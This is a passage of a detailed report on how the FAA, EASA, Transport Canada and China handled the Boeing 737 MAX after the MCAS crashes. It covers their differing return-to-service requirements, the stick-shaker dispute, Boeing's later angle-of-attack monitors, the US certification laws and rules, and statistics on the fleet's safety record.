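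Several commenters worried about the STAB OUT OF TRIM light, which can indicate an autopilot trim problem in flight or a computer fault on the ground. They cited Helios Airways Flight 522, which crashed in Greece in 2005 after confusion over a warning with two meanings. The FAA answered that the Helios warning was used in two procedures, whereas this light is used in only one.

### The Senate allegation

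In December 2020 the majority staff of the US Senate's commerce committee published a report on the FAA's safety oversight. Citing a whistleblower, they alleged that Boeing officials had coached test pilots before a simulator exercise on a runaway stabilizer by reminding them to go straight to the trim switch. One pilot then reacted in about four seconds, while a pilot in a separate test took about 16. The staff concluded that Boeing and the FAA had wanted to confirm the reaction time they had long assumed. They said an FAA employee had corroborated the whistleblower's account.

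The FAA responded that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations and that the design changes had dealt with the safety issues. Boeing said it took the findings seriously. If the account is right, the four-second result tells us nothing about airline pilots, who get no such reminder. The allegation does less to weaken the case for the new MCAS, which no longer depends on a pilot reaching the trim switch within four seconds. It gives more reason to doubt the other simulator trials, because Boeing also helped arrange them and only their conclusions are public.

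### The FlyersRights lawsuit

In 2019 FlyersRights, a US passenger group, asked the FAA for the technical documents on the redesign under the Freedom of Information Act so that outside experts could check it. The group sued when the agency did not hand over the documents. The FAA later released documents but blacked out much of the technical content as Boeing's confidential commercial information, which the act exempts from disclosure.

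A federal court in Washington ruled for the FAA in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. FlyersRights had argued that Boeing could not expect secrecy after FAA leaders publicly promised a transparent review. The appeals judges held that these general promises did not commit the agency to publishing a manufacturer's data. The case was about confidentiality, so no court examined whether the withheld documents supported the FAA's conclusions.

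## The European and Canadian reviews

Foreign regulators could see the Boeing data that the FAA withheld from the public. EASA and Transport Canada, Canada's aviation regulator, reviewed the redesign themselves while the FAA was still working on it. Both accepted the new MCAS software, but neither adopted the FAA's directive. They differed from the FAA mainly over how much a crew can handle after a sensor fails. The new software keeps a false reading from moving the stabilizer, but the reading still sets off alarms and corrupts the airspeed display on that sensor's side of the cockpit.

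### How MCAS escaped the first validation

When a country imports an airliner, its regulator usually validates the original certification rather than certifying the aeroplane from scratch. Nicholas Robinson, a Transport Canada official, told a House of Commons committee that the United States certifies the MAX as the state that builds it, and that Canada then checks whether the aeroplane meets Canadian rules and expectations. A validating authority cannot examine the whole design in depth, so it needs others to point out what is new.

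Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the MAX on 28 June 2012. An agreement between the United States and the European Union governed EASA's involvement, and EASA's engineers concentrated on the new features they knew about, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. According to EASA, it did not receive adequate notice that MCAS was new or critical. EASA validated the aeroplane in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it.

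Missing information explains only part of what EASA overlooked. In that first validation, EASA also looked at how crews manage unreliable airspeed and how Boeing applied the rules on separating wires, and the review after the accidents found serious problems in both areas.

EASA and Transport Canada still followed the FAA after the Lion Air crash. EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency directive and published it the same day, and Transport Canada also adopted it. According to Transport Canada's timeline of its work, *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020), Canada was then the only country to require new procedures and additional crew training.

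After the Ethiopian crash, the European and Canadian regulators acted on their own judgement. EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA, including foreign airlines' commercial flights to and from the European Union. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March. On 1 April EASA told the FAA that, before the aeroplane could return to service, it would assess Boeing's changes itself and search the rest of the flight control system for weaknesses like those in MCAS.

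### EASA's review of the whole flight control system

EASA audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace to check how they developed the new software. It traced the original fault to weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessments and in how Boeing checked and recorded its assumptions about pilots. EASA concluded that these weaknesses had kept Boeing from recognizing the danger of relying on a single angle-of-attack (AOA) vane.

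If the methods were at fault, other systems designed with them might also be unsafe, so EASA reviewed Boeing's functional hazard assessments for six systems. It found no unsafe condition, but it found enough problems to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. It concluded that the concerns about MCAS "were not an isolated case".

Boeing had analysed scenarios in which several failures happen at once or one failure leads to others, and had recorded the expected result of each. EASA's pilots flew a number of these scenarios in an engineering simulator, and some results differed from those Boeing had recorded. EASA also found that Boeing's analysis process gave far too little attention to human factors.

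EASA reported that none of the differences revealed an unsafe condition, but it did not publish their size or the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were. The differences still affect how much regulators can infer from a manufacturer's documents, because regulators have time to fly only a small fraction of the cases that a manufacturer analyses.

Boeing agreed to improve its safety assessment process and update several of the original analyses. EASA planned to check this work when it validated the 737-10, a longer MAX then in development, so it allowed the existing aeroplanes to fly before Boeing had corrected the analyses. EASA could justify the delay because its own checks had found no unsafe condition in those systems, but that justification depends on how well it chose what to check.

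EASA made a similar judgement about the rules on protection against lightning and strong radio fields, which the MAX did not fully meet. It confirmed that the shortcomings did not affect MCAS and left them to the normal process for aircraft in service.

The cockpit alerts were more closely tied to the accidents. The MAX kept a system of independent lights and messages from the earliest 737s. The Changed Product Rule had allowed Boeing, under certain conditions, to assess inherited parts against the standards that applied when those parts first appeared. The latest standard would have led to a modern centralized system. EASA found several weaknesses in the older system through simulator sessions, accident reports and trials with airline crews.

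EASA did not require a new alerting system before the MAX returned to service. It reasoned that the long service record of the 737 NG, which has similar alerts, did not suggest an unsafe condition. Instead, it added general procedures to the flight manual: one pilot keeps control while the other monitors the flight path, and the crew review all warning lights before choosing a checklist. Boeing also agreed to a full human factors assessment of the alerts within 12 months of the return.

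These procedures are a modest remedy, because they rely on a busy crew to sort several simultaneous alerts in an orderly way. The FAA's advisory board had left open a related concern about which alert a crew should deal with first. The new software should keep the stabilizer from adding to the emergency, which should give a crew more time to work through the alerts.

### The workload after one false reading

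Over successive generations, Boeing made more of the 737's systems depend on angle-of-attack (AOA) data. When one AOA vane fails, the pilots have to deal with the effects, which eventually lead them to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. EASA's simulator sessions confirmed that the version of this checklist used at the first validation gave crews too much to do.

During the joint evaluation of pilot training in September 2020, the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities also identified three areas of Boeing's proposed replacement checklist that the company might refine, according to the FAA. The FAA published these areas for comment in October and took the comments into account in its final training report on 16 November.

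EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2021-0039* (2021) contains the European version of the procedure. Working from memory, the crew disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and switch off the flight directors, which are guidance bars on the pilots' displays. They then set the nose 10 degrees up and the engines to 80 percent of reference fan speed if the flaps are extended, or 4 degrees up and 75 percent if the flaps are up.

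These settings keep the aeroplane flying safely while the crew work out which airspeed indicator to trust. If that isn't obvious, they look up in a table the speed the aeroplane should have at its current attitude and power. They reject any indicator that differs from the table by more than 20 knots or Mach 0.03. They reach the stick shaker step, on which the regulators disagreed, only after finding the most reliable speed and altitude.

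### Whether to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker

EASA and Transport Canada allow pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA does not include this step in its checklist. AIN's *Transport Canada To Lift Boeing 737 Max Ban on January 20* (2021) called the provision a key difference between the American and European directives.

EASA revised the unreliable-airspeed procedure to reduce the workload to a manageable level, and specifically listed the breaker step as part of the revision. EASA also notes in its checklist that silencing the false shaker makes it easier to recognize a real stall warning from the other side's shaker, which still works.

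Transport Canada's test pilots reached a similar view in simulator tests. The department's directive, as quoted in Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20*, called the constant noise and vibration "a significant impediment to the safe operation of the aeroplane". The department also cited the force on the control column. A false high reading can activate the elevator feel shift, which makes the column heavier near a stall to discourage the pilot from pulling further. The pilot then has to pull against extra force when the aeroplane is nowhere near stalling, and pulling the breaker removes that force.

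This last point matters more for the redesigned MAX than the noise does, because the aircraft's safety case assumes the pilot can hold the nose up with the column. Anything that makes the column needlessly heavy uses up some of the pilot's strength.

Aviation Week reported that operations experts in the FAA's Flight Standards branch supported the step, while engineers in Aircraft Certification opposed it. The engineers feared that a pilot would look away from the instruments or pull the wrong breaker. Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator and a former airline pilot with 737 experience, sided with the engineers, partly because of what he observed while flying the new training session with a failed AOA sensor. The Brazilian authority, ANAC, also did not adopt the step.

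The FAA's own simulator trial of the breaker supported its caution, and its advisory board had seen no objective grounds for rating the noise as hazardous. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the crew landed safely with the shaker active throughout, which also supports the FAA's position.

EASA and Transport Canada tried to reduce the risk of pilots pulling the wrong breaker by requiring coloured caps on the stick-shaker circuit breakers. EASA's order covers every MAX, including those Boeing built with the new software. The caps help a pilot recognize the correct breaker but do not make it easier to reach. The breakers are also on two separate panels, so a crew must first work out which side's shaker is activating falsely.

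The step's place in the checklist partly answers the FAA's objection. The crew reach it after stabilizing the aeroplane and looking for reliable speed and altitude readings, and they may skip it. A crew close to the ground can leave the shaker running, while a crew with an hour left to fly can have one pilot briefly leave the controls to pull the breaker. The FAA's tests are good evidence against pulling the breaker early in the emergency, but weaker evidence against pulling it later in the flight.

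### A higher autopilot limit and a ban on some approaches

EASA also imposed two limits unrelated to MCAS because it judged that Boeing had used invalid assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

On an approach with a single autopilot engaged, the crew must disconnect it before the aeroplane descends below a minimum height, which has to leave room for a pilot to notice that the autopilot has failed and recover. In the first validation, Boeing had allowed half a second for the pilot to recognize the failure. EASA found that Boeing's documents and analyses did not justify so short a time and changed it to one second. The resulting minimum is 111 feet above the ground for the 737-8 and 130 feet for the longer 737-9.

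The flight manual shows how much more altitude the aircraft loses in an autopilot failure when the pilot reacts late. In tests simulating a sudden, large control movement commanded by the autopilot on approach, both models lost 8 feet if the pilot began to recover immediately. With a delay of up to one second, the 737-8 lost 31 feet and the 737-9 lost 35. In level flight with the flaps up, the manual allows three seconds, the same reaction time that Boeing had used in its original analysis of MCAS, and the 737-8 lost 259 feet and the 737-9 lost 230. Losses that large are safe at cruising altitude but would be fatal near the runway.

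The other limit banned Required Navigation Performance – Authorization Required (RNP AR) approaches, a type of precision approach that airlines need special permission to fly. The aeroplane uses its own navigation equipment to follow a narrow path, often curved around high ground. A false AOA or airspeed reading could affect the accuracy that the approach requires.

Boeing had not run suitable simulator or flight tests of such failures during certification. EASA tested several scenarios in a full flight simulator, and the results did not fully meet the intent of its rules. It therefore banned these approaches until Boeing had completed the work needed to show compliance. EASA was less strict about the cockpit alerts, for which it accepted the service record of the NG. The difference makes sense because an airline can stop flying one kind of approach without grounding the aeroplane.

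EASA's simulator tests also led to changes to how the autopilot behaves near a stall. In some modes it now disconnects one second after the stick shaker activates. With the flaps down, it stops trimming the nose up once the speed falls three knots below a marked low-speed band on the pilot's display. Without that restriction, an autopilot holding altitude as the aeroplane slowed could leave it trimmed nose-high when the pilot took over.

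### Training and maintenance in the European directive

EASA published its proposed directive on 24 November 2020, took comments until 22 December and issued the final version on 27 January 2021. It has many of the same requirements as the FAA's order but also includes pilot training, which the FAA required separately.

Pilots must practise stabilizer trim, runaway stabilizer, the functions of MCAS and the flight control computer, unreliable airspeed, and several alerts at once. European airline crews took part in the joint evaluation that validated this training. Pilots who already fly the NG can do some of the exercises in an NG simulator, because the authorities found it equivalent for particular manoeuvres.

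The directive also requires simulator operators to check the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, and to declare a simulator unsuitable for trim wheel training if the force is unrealistic.

EASA defined new mandatory maintenance checks for failures in the flight control system that would otherwise remain hidden. Because these checks are due only every several thousand flight hours, EASA allowed the aeroplane to return to service before it had settled all the details.

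EASA also obtained a promise from Boeing to improve the reliability of the AOA data, first on the 737-10 and later on aeroplanes already in service. Foreign airlines flying into the European Union had to meet a separate safety directive.

### Transport Canada's validation

Transport Canada spent more than 15,000 hours over 20 months on its review. This is about a quarter of the FAA's total, but the two are not directly comparable because Transport Canada was assessing a certification that the FAA had carried out. The department had also taken part in the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

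From October 2019 to August 2020, Transport Canada engineers examined Boeing's data in parallel with the FAA. They also reviewed the results of the FAA's certification flights in late June 2020. The department's pilots tried proposed Canadian changes to the emergency procedures in a simulator and flew a MAX test aircraft in US airspace. The joint training evaluation followed in September. Transport Canada also says that it sent the FAA a list of its main concerns early in the process and that the other validating authorities later adopted those concerns.

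On the day the FAA lifted its grounding, the Canadian transport minister, Marc Garneau, announced that Canada's conditions would differ from the American ones, with additional procedures on the flight deck and before flight, and differences in training (Transport Canada, *Statement by Minister Garneau on Federal Aviation Administration's certification of changes*, 2020).

The department's documents give different dates for the validation. Transport Canada (2020), in a backgrounder published on 17 December, gives that day as the date on which its experts completed the review and validated the changes. Canada Gazette's *Order Approving the Interim Order Respecting Certain Training Requirements* (2021) dates the validation to 4 December. The later date may be when the department announced a decision it had already made. Validation allowed Canadian airlines to install the changes, but the MAX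 could not carry passengers in Canada until two legal orders had followed.

Transport Canada issued an airworthiness directive on 18 January 2021. According to a client summary by Landry, Tyler and Bedard (2021), *Transport Canada permits the Boeing 737 MAX to fly in Canadian Airspace*, the directive, CF-2021-02, required Canadian airlines to install the new flight control and display software, separate the stabilizer wires, fit the coloured caps, revise the flight manual, test the AOA sensors and make a readiness flight.

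The directive also addressed a smaller gap involving the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot on some MAXs that shows flight information against the outside view. The display did not yet show the AOA DISAGREE message. FlightGlobal reported that a software revision would add it later in 2021. Until then, the Canadian flight manual would warn crews not to expect the message there during an unreliable-airspeed event.

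Canada also changed the checklist for disagreeing altimeters. The revised checklist tells the crew that the aeroplane no longer meets the standard for reduced vertical separation, which allows airliners at high altitude to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. A crew that does not trust its altimeters needs the larger separation to protect its own aeroplane and others.

The other legal order covered training. Transport Canada publishes reports that set out the training pilots need for each aircraft type, but it cannot make airlines follow them. The department described this as a gap in its regulations. On 18 January the minister therefore issued an interim order, a temporary measure that lasts 14 days unless the government extends it. He issued new versions on 1 and 15 February, and the government extended the 15 February version until 15 February 2022.

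The order added demonstrations of a full stall and of the Speed Trim System to the training, along with simulator practice in handling a runaway stabilizer and silencing the stick shaker. It made little immediate difference to Canada's three MAX airlines, Air Canada, WestJet and Sunwing, because they had already revised their training programmes, which Transport Canada approved on 21 December. Neither the airlines nor the unions raised concerns about the order. However, it allowed the minister to require further changes.

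Canada reopened its airspace to the MAX at the end of 20 January 2021. Transport Canada said in *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements* (2021) that its extra measures did not imply that the American version was inherently unsafe. In its opinion, they gave pilots an option to reduce their workload in specific conditions and made parts of the training clearer.

The department's treatment of foreign airlines was consistent with that position. The directive and the interim order apply only to Canadian operators, so an American airline could fly a MAX without coloured caps into Toronto. The department would have had difficulty justifying this if it had thought the caps essential to safe flight.

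### The proposal to remove MCAS

On 19 November 2019, Jim Marko, who managed aircraft integration and safety assessment at Transport Canada, emailed his counterparts at the FAA, EASA and ANAC. The Air Current reported that he was "troubled" by unresolved issues and by new ones that kept appearing in the revised software, and that he saw no way forward except to remove MCAS from the aeroplane.

According to iNFOnews, Marko also wrote that, given the number of open issues, he felt "final decisions on acceptance will not be technically based". Transport Canada confirmed that the email was authentic. *Canadian official's critique of 737 MAX software reflects 'working-level' view* (Lampert and Shepardson, 2019) reported that the department called the proposal part of "working-level discussions" that it had not reviewed.

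Marko knew that removing MCAS would cause certification problems, but AVweb's *Canadian Official Suggests MCAS Be Scrapped On MAX* reported that he thought regulators could manage them. Whether he was right depends on how the aeroplane handles without MCAS.

At the start of its investigation, EASA examined how the MAX behaves without MCAS. In its flight tests, the aeroplane remained stable after losing MCAS and could still fly and land safely. EASA concluded that MCAS has only a limited role, adding to the aeroplane's stability and improving its stall characteristics in certain conditions, but that the aeroplane needs it to comply fully with the rules on stall demonstrations and pitch control.

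The Civil Aviation Administration of China's directive *Corrective actions of Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) unsafe condition* (2021) includes a flight manual entry that covers flight without MCAS. With the Speed Trim System failed and the flaps up, the MAX meets the controllability rules for such a failure at speeds up to the maximum operating speed and load factors up to 1.8, or until the first shaking that warns of a stall. At a load factor of 1.8, the wing carries 1.8 times the aeroplane's weight, as it would in a level turn at a bank angle of about 56 degrees. Airline pilots seldom bank beyond 30 degrees. Outside that range, the column force "may be slightly lower" than normal.

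These findings make Marko's proposal to remove MCAS more reasonable than it first sounds. MCAS, which caused two crashes, corrects a shortfall that few airline passengers will ever experience. Removing it would also have removed the signal that bypasses the switches at the base of the column, so pulling back could have stopped nose-down trim at all times, as on older 737s. The false signal in the June 2019 simulator test would then have had no bypass to activate.

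The argument against removing MCAS is that every MAX would then start every flight below the full standard. A lower standard is acceptable after a failure because failures are rare. EASA and the FAA do not allow even one planned flight below the full standard, since an airline may not dispatch a MAX whose Speed Trim function isn't working.

The FAA's analysis leads to the same result. Boeing would have needed to replace the function with another way of making the column heavier, such as changing the aeroplane's shape, or regulators would have had to exempt the aeroplane from the rules on column force. A replacement would have needed its own design work, safety analysis and flight tests. An exemption would have been quicker, but awkward for authorities trying to show they had stopped making allowances for Boeing.

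When Marko wrote the email, Boeing was still developing the checks between the two flight control computers, and the regulators were dissatisfied with the documents it had supplied. Marko was therefore judging unfinished software, which had already needed a major revision after it was supposedly complete. The FAA lifted its grounding almost exactly a year after the email, and Transport Canada accepted the finished version with MCAS still in it.

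That extra year and the additional European and Canadian requirements are evidence against his fear that the decision would be made for non-technical reasons. The case for removing MCAS was strongest while a fault in a single computer could still drive the stabilizer nose-down with the column switches bypassed. Once another computer could detect and stop that command, removing MCAS would have improved safety less, and the problem of meeting the handling rules would have remained.

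### Requirements of the three authorities

| | FAA | EASA | Transport Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to service | Grounding lifted 18 November 2020 | Directive issued 27 January 2021 | Directive issued 18 January 2021, airspace reopened at the end of 20 January |
| New flight control software, AOA DISAGREE on every MAX, wire separation, sensor test and readiness flight | Required | Required | Required |
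| False stick shaker | No step for silencing it | Pilots may pull the breaker, which must have a coloured cap | Pilots may pull the breaker, which must have a coloured cap |
| RNP AR approaches | No ban in its directive | Banned until compliance work is complete | No ban among its published measures |
| Minimum height with one autopilot on approach | No new limit in its directive | 111 feet for the 737-8, 130 feet for the 737-9 | No new limit among its published measures |
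| Additional crew procedures | None beyond the revised checklists | General procedures for handling alerts | Head-up display warning and an added altimeter step |
| Pilot training | Required separately from the directive | Required in the directive, with checks of simulator trim wheels | Required by interim order, with extra Speed Trim and full stall demonstrations |

China told its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March 2019 and approved the 737-8's return through a CAAC directive in December 2021. The directive requires the same software and coloured caps and lets pilots silence a false stick shaker.

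## Changes and service record since the return to service

When the 737 MAX returned to service, it still had two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes and no way to tell which one was wrong when they disagreed. EASA accepted this because Boeing had promised a later improvement. The FAA certified the 737-10, the first model to include the improvement, in October 2026, and that certification set the deadlines for modifying the other models. The improvement differs from the third AOA reading that many people had expected.

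### The third source that EASA asked for

According to Norris in Aviation Week in 2021, EASA first pushed for a third sensor that would calculate the angle independently of the two vanes. It then agreed to the return to service after Boeing committed to a "synthetic" sensor, which would derive the angle from other data. In its published description of the agreement, EASA wrote of an "AOA Integrity Enhancement" that would reduce the crew's work after a single AOA failure and make the system more reliable, but did not mention a third reading.

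### How a computed angle of attack works

With the wings level, the AOA is approximately the difference between the direction in which the nose points and the direction in which the aeroplane moves through the air:

*α* = *θ* − *γ*

Here *α* is the AOA, *θ* is the pitch of the nose above the horizon and *γ* is the angle of climb. An inertial system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers, can supply *θ* and *γ* without a vane. In *737 MAX*, a thread on a pilots' forum, CaptainSandL (2021) asked how Boeing might compute the AOA. One of the first replies proposed this method, but its writer then noticed that he had ignored the wind.

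Wind causes an error in the computed AOA because the inertial system measures movement over the ground, while the AOA depends on movement through the air. Suppose an aeroplane climbs at 10 degrees through the air at 160 knots with its nose 18 degrees up, giving a true AOA of 8 degrees. A 30-knot headwind reduces its ground speed but not its climb rate, so its path over the ground slopes up at about 12.3 degrees. The computed AOA is then 5.7 degrees, 2.3 degrees too low.

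A second method works back from lift. The wing must support the aeroplane's weight, and at a given speed only one AOA below the stall produces the right amount of lift:

*α* = *α*₀ + *nW* / (*qSk*)

In this formula *α*₀ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift, *n* is the load factor, *W* is the weight, *S* is the wing area and *k* is the gain in lift coefficient per degree. The pressure of the oncoming air, *q*, rises with the square of the airspeed, so a 5 percent error in airspeed changes the second term by about 10 percent.

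When the two vanes differ widely, even a rough estimate can identify the faulty one. Satcom Guru explained in 2019 that a computer can compare each vane with a third source. If one vane is correct, the estimate will be closer to it as long as the estimate's error is less than half the difference between the vanes. On the Ethiopian flight the vanes differed by 59.2 degrees, so an estimate that was 25 degrees out would still have identified the broken one. At the split-vane monitor's limit of 5.5 degrees, the estimate has to be accurate to within 2.75 degrees, and the headwind in the example uses up most of that margin.

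The estimate is also not fully independent of the vanes. A computer can correct for wind, but it normally works out the wind by comparing ground speed with airspeed, and a bad vane corrupts the airspeed on its side. The lift method uses airspeed directly. On the MAX, the unit that processes a vane's signal also contains the inertial sensors for that side, so a fault there could affect both the vane reading and the estimate meant to check it. One contributor to the forum thread thought that finding a third value would be fairly easy but connecting it to the 737's many separate computers would be hard.

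### Boeing's five monitors

Boeing kept the two vanes and added software that checks whether each one behaves as a working vane should. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, described five monitors that run on existing hardware and check the two physical sensors. He called the result a third source of AOA data, but nothing he described produces a third AOA value.

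Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains three of the monitors. As the aeroplane lifts its nose for take-off, a working vane should briefly give a high reading. Once the aeroplane is fast enough, the vane should read near zero. A bird strike can make a vane's reading jump to a very high value and its heater stop drawing current, so the software looks for those two signs together. When a vane fails a check, the software stops its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots see an AOA FAIL message that identifies the left or right vane.

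Both accident sensors should have failed one of these checks. The Lion Air vane read about 20 degrees too high throughout the flight, so it could not have read near zero when it should have. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading jumped and the heater failed at the same moment. In 2020 the FAA had declined a proposal to have the computer detect a broken vane.

Because the software checks each vane separately, it can in principle reject two vanes that are wrong in the same way, which the split-vane monitor cannot do. But it checks only for particular patterns, so a vane that swings normally at take-off and then reads a few degrees high might pass every check. Boeing does not give the thresholds.

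Ice could affect both vanes. PolicyRisk's *FAA Fixes Boeing 737s' Frozen Sensors Causing Fake Stall Freakouts* (2026) summarizes a directive that the FAA proposed in August 2026 for the 737-300, -400 and -500. Frozen vanes on these older models had set off the stick shaker as the aeroplanes accelerated to cruising speed, and the directive would require heaters on the cases of both sensors. If both vanes froze at nearly the same angle, comparing them would not reveal the fault, but a computed estimate would move away from both readings as the aeroplane levelled off. The three monitors that Boeing describes might miss such a fault because it appears long after take-off and involves no impact.

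Boeing tested the monitors by inserting simulated failures in flight. Its engineers also searched several million 737 NG and MAX flight records for AOA sensor failures and reported that the monitors would have caught every one. This evidence is useful because the failures occurred in airline service. It would be stronger if Boeing had also reported the number of failures and how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. If the engineers used the same records to design the monitors, the result is weaker evidence that the monitors will catch future failures.

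The package also gives pilots a switch for silencing a false stick shaker. The switch largely settles the regulators' dispute over the circuit breaker, because pilots no longer have to find and reach the breaker. Boeing says Canada required the switch, which Boeing treats as a backup for faults the monitors don't detect.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

The US Congress responded to the accidents with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to document safety assessments more fully and to evaluate how crews will interact with a design. It also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system once two years had passed. The MAX lacks one, and by late 2022 the FAA had not yet certified the 737-7 or the 737-10.

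Congress removed the obstacle in December 2022, in section 501 of a spending law. The alerting requirement now applies only to designs whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, so it does not cover the two MAX models. In return, Congress required safety improvements on every MAX. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), these are a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents.

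The law's use of the word "synthetic" did not require Boeing to compute a third angle of attack. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a December 2025 notice to airlines, explains that the law defines the improvements as those the FAA approves for the 737-10. Once the agency approved the monitors on that model, they became the standard for the others.

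The law set two deadlines, both counted from the 737-10's certification. After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the improvements. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the changes.

The arrangement was a sensible trade for the AOA problem, because it extended the improvement to aeroplanes already in service, which the 2020 act would not have covered. But it gave up the modern alerting system, whose absence EASA had identified as a source of several weaknesses. It also tied the fleet's deadline to the certification of the 737-10, which was repeatedly delayed. In 2021 Boeing planned to certify the 737-10 in 2023, and by 2023 it expected approval in 2024. Each delay extended the time the existing fleet could fly without the new monitors.

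### Certification of the 737-7 and 737-10, and the retrofit

The FAA certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026. Its statement (FAA, 2026) lists updated flight control software, changes to the crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It does not mention the enhanced AOA system, which Boeing had said would first appear on the 737-10, so early 737-7s may need the retrofit. *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 4 December that Southwest Airlines was about to receive the first 737-7 and that passenger flights would probably begin in spring 2027.

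The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Its approval set the law's deadlines at October 2027 for new aeroplanes and October 2029 for the existing fleet. In early December, Transport Canada expected to approve the model within weeks, according to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026). WestJet will be the first airline to receive it. EASA decides separately whether to validate the model.

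Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs by the end of September 2026. Retrofitting that many in three years means modifying about 70 a month, compared with the 47 new aeroplanes a month that Boeing was working towards in 2026. To prepare, Boeing began installing the wiring on new aeroplanes in the summer of 2022 and planned instructions that let airlines add it to older ones during heavy maintenance. In December 2025 the FAA told US airlines to expect the instructions for the remaining hardware after the 737-10's certification.

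The FAA plans to check that operators of US-registered aeroplanes meet the 2029 deadline. For fleets registered elsewhere, the pace depends on their own regulators and on Boeing's commitment to EASA. An aeroplane modified just before the deadline will have flown with the 2020 software and its longer checklist for a failed vane for almost nine years after the grounding ended.

### The FAA's 2024 safety assessment rule

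In August 2024, the FAA revised its general test for deciding whether an airliner's systems are safe enough, which the two laws had not changed. The new rule, *System Safety Assessments*, rewrote section 25.1309 of the airworthiness code and aligned the requirements for flight controls, engines and other systems.

The old section required that any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be extremely improbable. The principle that no single failure may cause such a condition came mainly from FAA guidance and rules for particular systems. The new section contains both requirements.

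The ban would not by itself have stopped the original MCAS, because it covers only conditions that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic, and Boeing had classified a false activation as major.

The rule also covers failures that stay hidden until something else breaks. If a catastrophic condition needs only two failures, and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. It must also keep the chance that the hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000 or less. For example, if a backup part fails silently once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that it has failed grows by about 1 in 100,000 with every hour since the last check, so mechanics or the software would have to test it at least every 100 hours. The MAX's cross-FCC trim monitor stays well under the 1 in 1,000 limit because the software tests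 its switches on every flight.

The 2024 rule is more cautious about pilots. It requires a system to give the crew the information they need to act in time, and controls and displays that minimize crew errors, but it sets no reaction time. A manufacturer may still count on the correct response if the crew has enough time and information and the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing claimed in 2017 that MCAS met all these conditions. The human factors evaluations under the 2020 act therefore address that error more directly, provided they test the assumptions on ordinary airline crews. The 2024 rule applies to new applications, so Boeing did not have to meet it for the 737-7 or the 737-10.

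### Incidents since the return

The best-known problems with the MAX since 2020 have involved other parts of the aeroplane. According to the FAA (2021), Boeing advised airlines in April 2021 to stop flying some MAX aircraft because of a manufacturing fault that could affect a backup power control unit. Two engine-related smoke events occurred in 2023, and AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the inspector general still considered pilots vulnerable to a repeat.

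In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA then capped Boeing's production until October 2025 (Quartz, 2026). The event revealed poor manufacturing quality, a different kind of failure from the MCAS design error.

A software fault in 2026 affected the flight management computer, which plans and follows the route, but did not involve MCAS. If the pilots alter the programmed path after a missed approach, the computer can drop out of the mode that guides the aeroplane vertically. Outlook Business' *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch* reports that Boeing told operators to rely on existing procedures while it worked on a fix. The FAA reviewed the fault before certifying the 737-10 and found no safety concern.

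In June 2021 the FAA required repeated checks of the MAX's automatic flight control system for hidden failures. EASA had planned a similar directive when it approved the aircraft's return to service. The checks are needed because the safety analysis of the software redesign depends on mechanics finding such failures within a certain number of flight hours.

### What flights without an accident can prove

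News coverage of the 737-10's certification still referred to two fatal MAX accidents, in 2018 and 2019. The absence of a third is good news, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of flights since the return to service.

If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of none in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that gives an accident-free record a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

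| Flights without a fatal accident | Upper bound, fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 250,000 | 12 |
| 750,000 | 4 |
| 3 million | 1 |
| 7.3 million | 0.4 |
| 30 million | 0.1 |

Before the grounding, the MAX carried passengers for just under 22 months and made roughly half a million flights. Two of those flights ended in fatal accidents, a rate of about 4 per million. With the new software, the MAX therefore had to make some 750,000 flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen.

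The fleet passed that number long ago. The 7.3 million flights in the table is a rough and probably low estimate, which assumes an average of 1,000 aeroplanes each making four flights a day for five years. With that estimate, the upper bound is about a tenth of the old rate.

The earlier rate of 4 per million is based on only two accidents, which are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per million. If the rate had never changed, the chance that both accidents would fall in the first half-million of 7.8 million flights would be about 0.4 percent. The earlier period ended because of the second crash, which somewhat inflates its rate, but chance is still a poor explanation for the improvement.

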